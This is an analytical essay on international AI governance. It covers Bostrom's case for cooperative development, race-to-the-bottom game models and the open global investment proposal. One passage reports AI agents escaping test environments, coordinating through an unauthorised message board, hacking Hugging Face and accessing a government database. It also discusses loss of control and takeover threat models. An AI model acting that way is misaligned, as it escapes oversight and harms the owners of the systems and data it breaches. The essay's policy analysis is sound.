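# Should an international body for AI be cooperative and multilateral? Bostrom's argument and the nuclear analogy

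## What an international body for AI could be asked to do

An international body for artificial intelligence (AI) would let states jointly manage the most capable AI systems. Proposals range from a panel of scientists to an agency with inspectors. Many borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said the world must now regulate AI as it had once regulated the atom. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any new global governance structure, as ABC News reported in *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

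It is hard to say how far apart the two men were, because "international body" can mean very different things. A proposal has to specify whether the body works by consent or by pressure, which states belong to it, and what it does: advise, set standards, inspect, restrict, share benefits or build AI itself. These are separate questions, though it is easy to argue as if answering one settled the others.

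### Consent, pressure and membership

Cooperative governance rests on consent and on gains that rivals share, while coercive governance works through threats, one party's dominance, or denial, which means keeping a rival from getting something it wants. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) mentions what amounts to a case of denial, the American, Japanese and Dutch export controls that blocked the sale of certain AI chips and chip-making equipment to China.

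Ho and colleagues suggest that access to AI technology or computing resources could go only to states that take part in a governance regime. They add that states might refuse AI imports from countries that the governing body has not certified, much as states already close their airspace to flights from places without international aviation certification. Such conditions are an offer to a state that would gain something it could not otherwise have had, but a threat to one that would lose a market it already had, even if every step follows the rules.

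Membership is a separate matter. A body could be universal, like the UN, or limited to a chosen group of states or just two. States could also rely on national rules alone, with no international body. Russia's deputy ambassador leaned toward this option at the September meeting, saying that states should decide on controls at the national level, according to 尚 and 谭's report for the Chinese state news agency, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

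"Multilateral" here means open in principle to many states under common rules, which is narrower than its everyday diplomatic meaning. A club of invited allies does not qualify, however large it is. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls such clubs "minilateral". It also describes bodies in which companies and civil society groups are formal members alongside governments, an option that matters because private firms build the leading AI systems.

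Small groups can act sooner. Ho and colleagues think a few leading AI states may have to address urgent risks first, and that wider membership matters more when the aim is long-term consensus. They also warn that a small group may find it harder to recruit other countries later. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an account of that September's UN meetings by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes efforts of different sizes proceeding at once: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and the UN's new processes open to all member states.

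The American-Chinese deal is cooperative but not multilateral. At a summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Both consented and stand to gain from an early warning, but no other state takes part. The deal is also limited. In mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). But even a full arms treaty between the two powers, with limits and inspectors, would not be multilateral if it excluded all other states.

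Security Council resolution 1373, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is an example of the opposite combination. It ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets, and was the origin of what Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) calls the Council's counter-terrorism machinery. Only fifteen states voted, but the rest had to comply because the UN Charter obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions. They had consented only in the very general sense that they accepted the Charter when they joined. The Council would have less power over AI, because each of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. The two leading AI powers are both permanent members, so the Council could impose AI rules on almost any state except the two whose participation matters most.

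### The technology in question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. A rule that names particular systems or a fixed level of performance therefore soon covers the wrong systems.

By late 2026, frontier systems work as agents that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, sometimes in large groups. The Center on International Cooperation reports that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health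 statistics. These incidents are evidence about capability as much as about safety, since breaking into a network requires the ability to navigate it.

Superintelligence, a further step, is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive fields. AI that does AI research is one possible route to it. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed an automated AI researcher among the things the company was working to build. President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI of any kind, so an American official who uses the term may be referring to AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two texts of the September agreement and shows that the new channel is for "SI incidents" in the White House's text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one.

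Compute, the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run AI systems, matters especially to anyone who wants to govern AI. It is physical and expensive, and a small number of countries dominate the chip supply chain and the cloud computing industry, so Ho and colleagues think it may be possible to track large training efforts. They also cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A threshold that catches only the largest data centres today will therefore soon miss equally capable systems.

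Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Training may take an enormous data centre, but the result is a file, and anyone with a copy can run it on far less hardware. A thief can copy the weights, and a developer who publishes them cannot retrieve the copies other people have made.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It differs from misuse, where a person directs the system to do harm. The July break-out makes the worry more concrete, though agents that escape from a test are still far from a system that nobody can stop. Before the Council met, there were already warnings that AI could soon improve itself and escape human control, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

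### Six possible functions

Ho and colleagues list eight functions for international institutions, and the Carnegie Endowment lists four. The lists overlap heavily, and six functions cover both.

| Function | What the body would do | What it would need from states |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Assess the evidence on risks and benefits and publish a common account | Experts, and some distance from politics |
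| Set standards | Write rules for testing, security and incident reporting, and help states apply them | Willingness to put the rules into national law |
| Inspect | Check declarations, audit models, visit data centres | Access to sites and to secrets |
| Restrict | Limit certain uses, inputs such as compute, or the capability of new systems | Giving up something they could otherwise build or buy |
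| Share benefits | Provide access to advanced AI, with training and infrastructure | Money, and deals with the firms that own the systems |
| Build | Develop frontier AI, or do safety research, in a joint project | Money, chips and scarce researchers |

Advice is the most developed function. The UN has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the Center on International Cooperation credits with a detailed public account of the July break-out. Ho and colleagues expected the work to be hard because research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce and experts disagreed even about whether extinction was a serious possibility. By comparison, the UN's climate panel had 14,000 papers to draw on for a recent assessment and 234 scientists from 66 states to write it. Broad political representation might make an AI panel more legitimate but also less able to reach agreement.

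Much of what speakers asked for at the Security Council was standard-setting. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and assessing their risks, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). These requests are modest, and shared standards also have commercial appeal, because developers may hesitate to sell into countries whose rules clash with those at home. The main obstacle is that international standard-setting is slow, so a standard written for last year's models may be of little use.

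An international body could monitor states more or less intrusively. In the mildest version, states report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In a stronger version, outsiders review whether a country's regulator is doing its job. In the strongest, inspectors visit large data centres, which is the closest parallel to the IAEA. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. That seems right, since self-reporting requires some paperwork from a government, while inspectors in a data centre might pass secrets to a rival.

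Proposals to "restrict" AI differ widely. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested to the Council a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Nearly every state has already renounced those weapons by treaty, so the ban would require little that is new. Controlling inputs would require more, because the same chips that could train a dangerous model also serve hospitals and banks. In November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* endorsed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A binding international limit would require the leading states and companies to stop short of something they could build, and each would want to know that the others had stopped too. Such a limit would therefore be hard to maintain without inspection, whereas advice and most standards can work without it.

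Ho and colleagues doubt that sharing the benefits of AI would be easy. Many societies lack the schools, networks and local businesses to make much use of an advanced model even if they receive one free, and a body that hands out powerful general-purpose systems may spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones. But access is one of the few things such a body could offer states in exchange for accepting inspection or restriction, so without it, weaker states would need some other reason to join.

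Ho and colleagues sketch a body that would build AI as a partnership between governments and companies. It could buy access to technology from existing developers or pay them to develop what it needs. A joint project could also do only safety research, but it would need access to the companies' models and might draw safety researchers away from the firms that have the frontier systems.

Which of these functions the world needs depends on which threats one fears most, and reducing one threat can make another worse. Bengio warned the Council of three: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Wide access to strong models spreads power but makes misuse easier. Tight control of compute and weights makes misuse harder but gives great power to whoever holds the controls. A single joint project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also put the most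 capable system under one organization's control.

Partly for such reasons, the Carnegie Endowment expects a "regime complex" rather than a single body. This is a set of overlapping institutions with different members and tasks, none of them in charge of the rest. A universal panel might give advice while a handful of states negotiate over military uses. The arrangement suits a field that needs progress on several problems at once, but the Carnegie Endowment acknowledges that it also leaves gaps, duplicates work, and lets governments choose whichever forum they prefer.

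### Bostrom and the nuclear comparison

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), argues that humanity should develop superintelligence cooperatively and for the benefit of all. In 2025 he proposed a model in which companies develop advanced AI under government rules and investors anywhere in the world may own shares in those companies. He doubted that a new international project was practical.

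Even if the case for cooperation holds, it may not extend to a multilateral body. As Bostrom's two positions show, someone can want the gains from AI to reach everyone, and want rivals not to race, but see no good way to achieve this through a new organisation of states.

The other question is whether nuclear history supports the case. In spring 2023 Altman and two other OpenAI cofounders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an IAEA for superintelligence. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea, but by the Carnegie Endowment's account the search for a single institution had faded within a year. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a study of how scholars use the comparison, finds that nuclear models are especially prominent in proposals for safety standards, compliance monitoring and verification. It also finds considerable criticism, including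 the objection that AI develops faster than institutions can respond. Nuclear history includes inspections, but also a failed plan for international ownership and decades in which rivals relied on threats, so one must first ask which part of that history a proposal for AI appeals to.

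## Bostrom's argument that advanced AI should be developed cooperatively

Bostrom makes his case for cooperation in two chapters of *Superintelligence*. In chapter 5 he considers whether one AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to determine everyone's future. In chapter 14 he considers how several projects would behave if each believed it might gain such a lead. The projects could belong to companies or states, and most of the argument applies to both.

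### The argument in premises

1. The leading project could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination.
2. When several projects are close together and the winner stands to gain a great deal, each has a reason to skimp on safety in order to finish first.
3. Racing also invites conflict, because those who expect to lose may try to stop the winner by other means.
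4. Collaboration eases the pressure, lets developers share ideas about safety, and spreads the benefits more widely.
5. Agreement is easier early on, while nobody knows who will win.

Bostrom concludes that developers should collaborate, and should begin well before superintelligence is near.

The premise about a decisive advantage is the most unusual. In *Superintelligence 7*, her notes on chapter 5 for an online reading group, Katja Grace (2014) puts the historical gap between a leading project and the next at a few months to a few years. Leads of that size have seldom let anyone take over the world. Bostrom thinks AI could be different because AI systems may one day improve AI themselves. Progress would then accelerate, and a project that was only slightly behind when the acceleration began could be far behind when the leader reached superintelligence. The leader might then form a "singleton",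 a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination, even if others objected to the solutions.

*Superintelligence 28*, the group's notes on chapter 14, lists some further gains from collaboration. Progress would be slower, which leaves more time to respond to problems. The outcome would also be more equal, and rivals may accept equal shares more readily than one would expect, because a person who already has a fortune gains little from doubling it. Bostrom cautions that the rich might go on wanting more money if it could one day buy extra years of life. He also doubts that cooperation before superintelligence always leads to more cooperation afterwards. A ruthless race could also end in a kind of coordination, if one winner imposed order on everybody else without their consent.

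### From a pledge to a joint project

Bostrom proposed starting with the common good principle, under which anyone who builds superintelligence should do so "only for the benefit of all of humanity", guided by moral ideals that most people share. In 2014 few people took the prospect of superintelligence seriously enough to negotiate over it, so he thought spreading a principle might be the most anyone could do.

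A company could go a little further and sign a windfall clause, a promise to give away any profits above some extraordinary level. Signing is easy because the promise costs almost nothing while the profits are hypothetical, but it is unclear who would enforce it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds the clause to a formal model of an AI race. Rival teams could also pool their work, and companies could merge or buy stakes in each other. Bostrom's 2025 model of worldwide shareholding takes this shared ownership much further.

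At the far end of the range, states would run a joint international project. Bostrom thinks it might need a nearly infeasible level of security, with its scientists almost completely cut off from the outside world. It would have little in common with an open scientific collaboration such as CERN, the European physics laboratory, except that several countries would take part.

Only the joint project requires states to create anything together, and two states would be enough. The common good principle concerns who should benefit and does not specify who should decide, so a single company could satisfy it by sharing its gains with everyone.

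### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the premise about safety into a small mathematical model. The paper first came out as a technical report and then appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a winner that chose s = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

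A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so the effect of doing so depends on the maximum capability μ. Ability mostly decides the race when μ is 10, but when μ is close to 0, the teams are nearly equal in ability and whoever takes the biggest risk wins.

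Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. Take two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, neither of which knows either team's capability. Suppose both choose a safety level of 0.5. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 and losing is worth nothing, so the team gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, so it also loses 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its level, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

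A team that knows its own capability but nobody else's takes more risk the weaker it is. With two teams and full enmity, each sets its safety level at half its capability, up to the maximum of 1.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader needs to consider only the runner-up. If their capabilities are 1.2 and 0.9, then at full enmity the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.3, the gap between them, because above that the runner-up could overtake it by dropping all precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70%. If enmity falls by half (e = 0.5), the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, because the runner-up now minds losing less and gains nothing by winning recklessly instead of letting the leader win fairly safely.

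In general, where x is a team's own capability and Δ is the gap between the top two:

| What teams know | Safety level in equilibrium | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ / (en), at most 1 | 1 − μ / (en), or 0 once μ reaches en |
| Their own capability | x / (en − e + 1), at most 1 | 1 − nμ / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ / ((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ / e for the leader, at most 1 | 1 − μ / (e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise add (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

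For two teams, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability μ | Enmity e | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every column, which is the model's main support for cooperation. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging projects. Mergers help because extra teams usually increase the danger. With μ = 2 and full enmity, going from two teams to five raises the three chances of disaster from 0%, 33% and 42% to 60%, 67% and 67%. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for a lot. More teams can then make the race slightly safer, because only weak teams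 take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

The directions of the effects are more useful than the percentages, which should not be read as forecasts. Nobody knows how to measure μ or e for real companies, and the model leaves out money, time and governments.

### When knowing more makes things worse

Teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities are never in more danger than teams that know something, and are usually in much less. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". A team that lacks this knowledge has to choose one moderate level of caution for all situations. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions drastically.

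An international body that promotes transparency might therefore increase the danger, since an accurate ranking of every developer's capabilities could show the runner-up exactly when to take a risk. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could say that researchers were effectively ignorant of their own abilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. Developers now sell their models and rivals can try them out, so total ignorance is no longer possible. The remaining choice is how much private knowledge to make public, and the results in the table are mixed. Publicity makes the race more dangerous when μ = 2, but it cuts the chance of disaster from 56% to 42% when μ = 1 and enmity is moderate. Armstrong and colleagues recommend more sharing in some conditions and more secrecy in others, and they note that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement would need.

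The model also leaves out what inspectors would mainly do, which is check how careful developers are. Each team chooses its safety level once and cannot promise to be careful if its rivals are, check whether they kept their word, or respond if they did not. "Transparency" can mean publishing how capable a developer is or checking how careful it is, and the curse applies only to publishing capability.

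### Later models

Economists have since built models in which rivals can watch and react. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each decide when to stop development permanently. The danger grows as the more advanced firm advances further, and it disappears once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by itself. Development goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it, and at most as far as a firm would take it if it assumed its rival was standing still.

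The outcome changes if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. Each firm would like both to stop, but neither wants to stop first, since it would lose ground before the other noticed. With slow enough detection, racing forever becomes an equilibrium and disaster is certain. Faster detection mostly helps, but when firms suspect that a rival might never stop, it also makes them more tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

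An extension in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) drops the assumption that stopping removes the danger. The speed at which the risk grows then restrains the firms, and a severe but constant risk does not stop them. Firms that already face a high chance of ruin have little future left to protect. This gives less reason to hope that developers will cooperate once the danger looks severe enough.

In a second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can speed up, slow down, pause and restart. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and the danger begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of it. When the risk is low, firms race. When it is high, both firms racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. In between, racing and restraint can each sustain themselves, and which one happens depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

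The middle zone shows why it is hard to be the first to slow down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races. That small difference is enough to keep the race going, even though both firms would prefer mutual restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three zones in a simpler game, where a developer either always plays safe or never does. Only the unsafe outcome is stable if the private risk of unsafe development is below about 52%, and only the safe outcome is stable if it is above about 92%. Between those values, either can last.

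Fudenberg and Koh then hide part of the firms' progress, so that a new model becomes visible only when a firm releases it. In the middle zone, the firms can sustain restraint only if the delay before release is short enough, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a large lead before anyone can respond. Here openness about capabilities makes the race safer, the reverse of the 2013 result at high enmity. The newer assumption seems closer to real AI development, which goes on for years and gives rivals many chances to react. But racing remains an equilibrium at every delay, and Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms agree on how large the risk is, when in reality disagreement about the risk is much of the problem.

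This suggests that an international body should promptly check whether developers are keeping to an agreed pace. Publishing a league table would be less useful, and could do harm if there were no agreement. The result about the number of competitors has held up better. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

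### Criteria for a good policy

The race model covers only the danger of building AI carelessly. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) ask what else a good policy should achieve. They want criteria that people with different politics could accept, so they avoid choosing a moral theory. They call their method a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for arrows that give a direction at every point. For instance, whatever someone's current view on equality, the prospect of superintelligence may give them a reason to move in a certain direction from it.

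| Area | What a policy should provide |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Fairly quick progress; safe AI; emergency measures if coordination is about to fail catastrophically; little chaos |
| Allocation | Some benefit for everyone; at least a little spending on a wide range of values; no needless upheaval in who holds wealth and power |
| Population | No mistreatment of digital minds that can suffer; coordinated decisions about creating new minds |
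| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding; speed and decisiveness; rules that can adapt |

The criterion of universal benefit rests on fairness. If superintelligence could kill everyone, then a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI shares the risk, so she ought to share the gains. Bostrom and colleagues add that sharing the gains could become cheap. At 2018 population levels, a basic income of $40,000 a year for everyone would take 5% of world output if the world economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. In a world that rich, it matters more that a wealthy state gives something than whether it gives 0.1% or 10%.

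People also have a selfish reason to share while no one knows who will win. Most would rather be sure of a comfortable life than gamble on enormous riches, so they should welcome a sharing scheme that works like insurance. They should also want power to be spread widely. Bostrom and colleagues point out that most people would prefer certain control over their own life to a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

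Some of the other criteria fit badly with an ordinary multilateral organisation. Bostrom and colleagues want to be able to set up global arrangements much faster than states usually negotiate and ratify treaties. Alternatively, they allow for slowing AI down enough for existing procedures to keep up, but that would also take an agreement.

Bostrom and colleagues also see a problem with consent, which any cooperative arrangement depends on. A sufficiently advanced AI might be able to persuade almost anyone to accept almost any deal, and a treaty signed under that influence would not really be voluntary. They suggest that consent might count only if the weaker party had a qualified AI adviser of its own. This is another reason to reach agreement early, before AI becomes that persuasive.

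The criterion of emergency measures departs furthest from cooperation. Bostrom and colleagues want someone to be able to stop a potentially catastrophic failure of global coordination, possibly through intensive surveillance or a singleton. They mention preparing for this by strengthening global institutions, or by favouring a path of development that gives some actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if necessary. Such an advantage is therefore a possible safeguard, even though the same kind of dominance makes a race so dangerous.

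### The vulnerable world argument

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom explains why such measures might be necessary. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (technologies with mixed effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

His main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones require uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce, but nobody knew this before doing the physics. If anyone could have built a bomb at home from common materials, a few people bent on mass murder could have kept destroying cities. Other black balls would lead governments to cause the destruction. For example, if a weapon let whichever state struck first destroy its enemies safely, even peaceful states would be under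 pressure to attack.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued invention will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its current "semi-anarchic" condition. In this condition, as he describes it, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and for almost any act, some of the world's billions of people will want to do it. He considers restricting dangerous research and changing what people want, but he does not expect either to be enough in general. That leaves much stronger policing within countries and much stronger governance between them. He does not claim to know that such a devastating technology is there to be discovered, and he grants that institutions this powerful would themselves be dangerous.

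Superintelligence could draw such balls quickly, since it would speed up research in every field, and it could be one itself. The argument applies wherever someone could use the technology, so it supports worldwide coverage more strongly than anything in the race model does. But a dominant state could provide that coverage just as a treaty organisation could, and the states it protected might have no say in it.

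### Objections to the premises

Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Arizona State University, objected in *Superintelligence 28* that many of Bostrom's proposals depend on AI being easy to improve once it reaches a certain point. If progress is slow and difficult, a secretive international project makes much less sense. His published review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), cites several people who doubted that one project could get far ahead of the rest. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no one place to improve it. Bengio thought growing complexity might stall AI progress.

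Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated in a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7* that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought a jump of that size was unlikely, and noted that new technologies usually spread.

Events since Bostrom made his argument have supported his view of how fast AI could advance more than his view that one developer could pull far ahead. Self-improving AI is no longer a remote idea now that OpenAI is openly working on an automated AI researcher. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Chinese models whose weights anyone can download are closing the gap with the American leaders. Several developers can speed up together without any of them pulling ahead. This weakens the premise about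 world domination and the case for a secret joint project. It does little to weaken the premise about safety, since developers will cut corners for any large enough prize, and they cut the most in a close race.

Brundage also questioned whether safety and speed really conflict. Customers might reward careful companies, and an AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful at all. This is plausible for everyday reliability but less so for a rare catastrophe that no customer has yet experienced. The people who run the companies also seem to feel the conflict. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would favour a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, and added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Anthropic has since said that a pause by one company would only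 "change who the front-runner is", in a passage Lawfare quotes.

Another objection is that large joint projects are clumsy. A software developer who commented on *Superintelligence 28* thought that small teams in one office write the best software, and pointed to the troubled international effort to build a nuclear fusion reactor. The commenter acknowledged that this was a hunch from experience. Bostrom could reply that slower progress is one of the benefits he wants, but that works only if no faster rival stays outside, because a careful project makes no one safer if a reckless competitor overtakes it. The commenter's alternative, in which one small team builds the system while outside teams study its work and look for flaws, is better suited to that risk.

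Partners may also cheat. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, a reader called Larks argued that a state leaving a joint nuclear project still has to build reactors and obtain the material for a bomb, while a state leaving a joint AI project might only have to steal some thumb drives. This risk is one reason for the extreme security Bostrom has in mind, which slows a project even more.

Another problem is that the leader may not want to share. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 28* expected everyone to support the common good principle until somebody gained an advantage. In his review, Brundage similarly objects that Bostrom does not explain how to get competing companies to invest in each other. The premise about early agreement was meant to deal with this problem, but it has weakened with time. In 2014 many countries could still imagine building superintelligence first. By 2026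 the United States and China are far ahead, and most other states know that they would be asking for a share of another country's gains. The insurance argument still applies to the two leaders, because it is uncertain which of them will get there first.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a leader should cooperate even for selfish reasons. A state races because it thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If that is true, its rival has reason to fear that advantage and may go to war to prevent it. Racing also raises the chance that the winner loses control of the system it has built. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Their argument assumes that governments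 are rational and put survival first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives a less hopeful view of officials, who might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed worse. It adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to work together on safety, so trust may be hardest to build during a race, when states most need it.

### Which premises call for wide membership

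The premises about safety and conflict support cooperation between the parties that are racing. In the race model, the danger depends on the number of teams and how strongly each objects to the others winning. If a hundred states without a frontier AI developer signed a treaty, neither factor would change. A pact between the United States and China that bound their leading companies would bring most of the benefit, and it would be cooperative without being multilateral. Pooling ideas about safety likewise depends on cooperation among the people who have those ideas.

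The premise about a decisive advantage does not clearly support cooperation, because it gives rivals a reason to fear the race but the leader a reason to try to win it. Katzke and Futerman's answer to such a leader is again an argument for a deal between the main rivals.

Spreading the benefits includes everyone, but only as recipients. Bostrom and colleagues say that the girl in the village is owed compensation, not that her government is owed a vote, and a single rich state or company could pay her. The better argument for membership is that she cannot rely on being paid, because nobody could enforce a promise made by a project that had come to dominate the world. States outside the race would be safer if they had a share of control before it ended. A multilateral body might give them that share if it controlled something important, such as compute.

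Whether safety requires wide membership depends on how far dangerous AI spreads. In a comparison of global public goods, AI Impacts (2016), a research group, distinguishes the non-use of nuclear weapons, which requires countries to agree on what they will not do, from the eradication of a disease, which requires every country to meet a minimum standard because the disease can return from any country that fails. AI resembles the first case as long as only a few developers can build dangerous systems, so restraint by those few may be enough. It becomes more like the second as training gets cheaper and copies of the model weights spread.

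Christiano's objection therefore weakens one of Bostrom's arguments but supports another. If technology spreads quickly, no project is likely to dominate the world, and Bostrom's 2014 argument loses its most dramatic premise. But rapid spread strengthens the vulnerable world argument, and with it the case for rules that cover almost every state.

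## Bostrom's later proposal to open AI companies to investors worldwide

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) details his model of worldwide shareholding, which he calls open global investment (OGI). The companies in this model develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he treats as a stage on the way to superintelligence.

Bostrom describes the model as "basically the status quo", or more precisely as an ideal that current arrangements roughly approximate. So the paper partly argues for keeping those arrangements, and above all against letting the United States nationalise its AI companies.

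### How the model works

Bostrom illustrates the model with an imaginary American company called AGI Corp. Its shares trade publicly, and buyers include private investors, pension funds and state-owned sovereign wealth funds. Rivals of the United States may also buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Ideally, charities that exist to benefit humanity also hold a significant portion.

Under Bostrom's proposal, investors' voting power need not match their share of the profits. In his example, a class A share carries one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share a thousand. Anyone may buy class A shares, but B and C could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with some C shares going to founders. These numbers are only illustrative. If the company issued 100 million A shares and one million C shares, the C shares would make up 1% of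 the total and carry 91% of the votes. In a footnote, he adds that the US could use access to class C shares as leverage to get other countries to join its restrictions on chip exports.

The host government keeps the power to regulate. It can ban a product, vet staff, or halt development until the company meets safety standards. Bostrom expects ordinary rule-making to be too slow if AI advances very fast, so he suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials stationed inside the company, or a standing oversight board. Either the company or the government could then stop a dangerous system, whereas only the government could do so in a government-run project.

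Other governments have less power, but they can vote their shares, regulate AI products at home and apply diplomatic pressure. If AGI Corp is a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to a public mission as well as to shareholders, they could also sue it in American courts for neglecting that mission.

Foreign investors would gain little from this if the US government seized the company once it became enormously valuable. Bostrom therefore wants American leaders to promise not to nationalise it, tax away its profits or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could also place data centres and intellectual property abroad, much as oil and mining firms protect themselves in countries with unstable governments. Influential Americans who owned shares would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

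Bostrom's most unusual safeguard would give several countries a cryptographic key each. They would use the keys to send regular signed messages to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. If twelve countries held keys and the data centres needed five messages, seven countries could withhold theirs without any effect, but if an eighth joined them, the data centres would stop. No single country could sabotage the project, but two-thirds of them together could halt it until they were satisfied that it was respecting their rights as investors.

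Bostrom intends the keys to protect investors, but they could also be used to enforce a safety agreement. They are the only part of the model that would give many states joint control under a common rule. The rest of OGI is multilateral only in the loose sense that states can invest, while the host writes the rules.

### One company or several

Bostrom describes two versions of the model and does not choose between them. In OGI-1, a single company leads, and governments help it stay ahead with subsidies, exemptions from competition law and limits on its rivals' access to chips. It may also buy those rivals. In OGI-N, several companies compete, as they do now, and none gets this special treatment.

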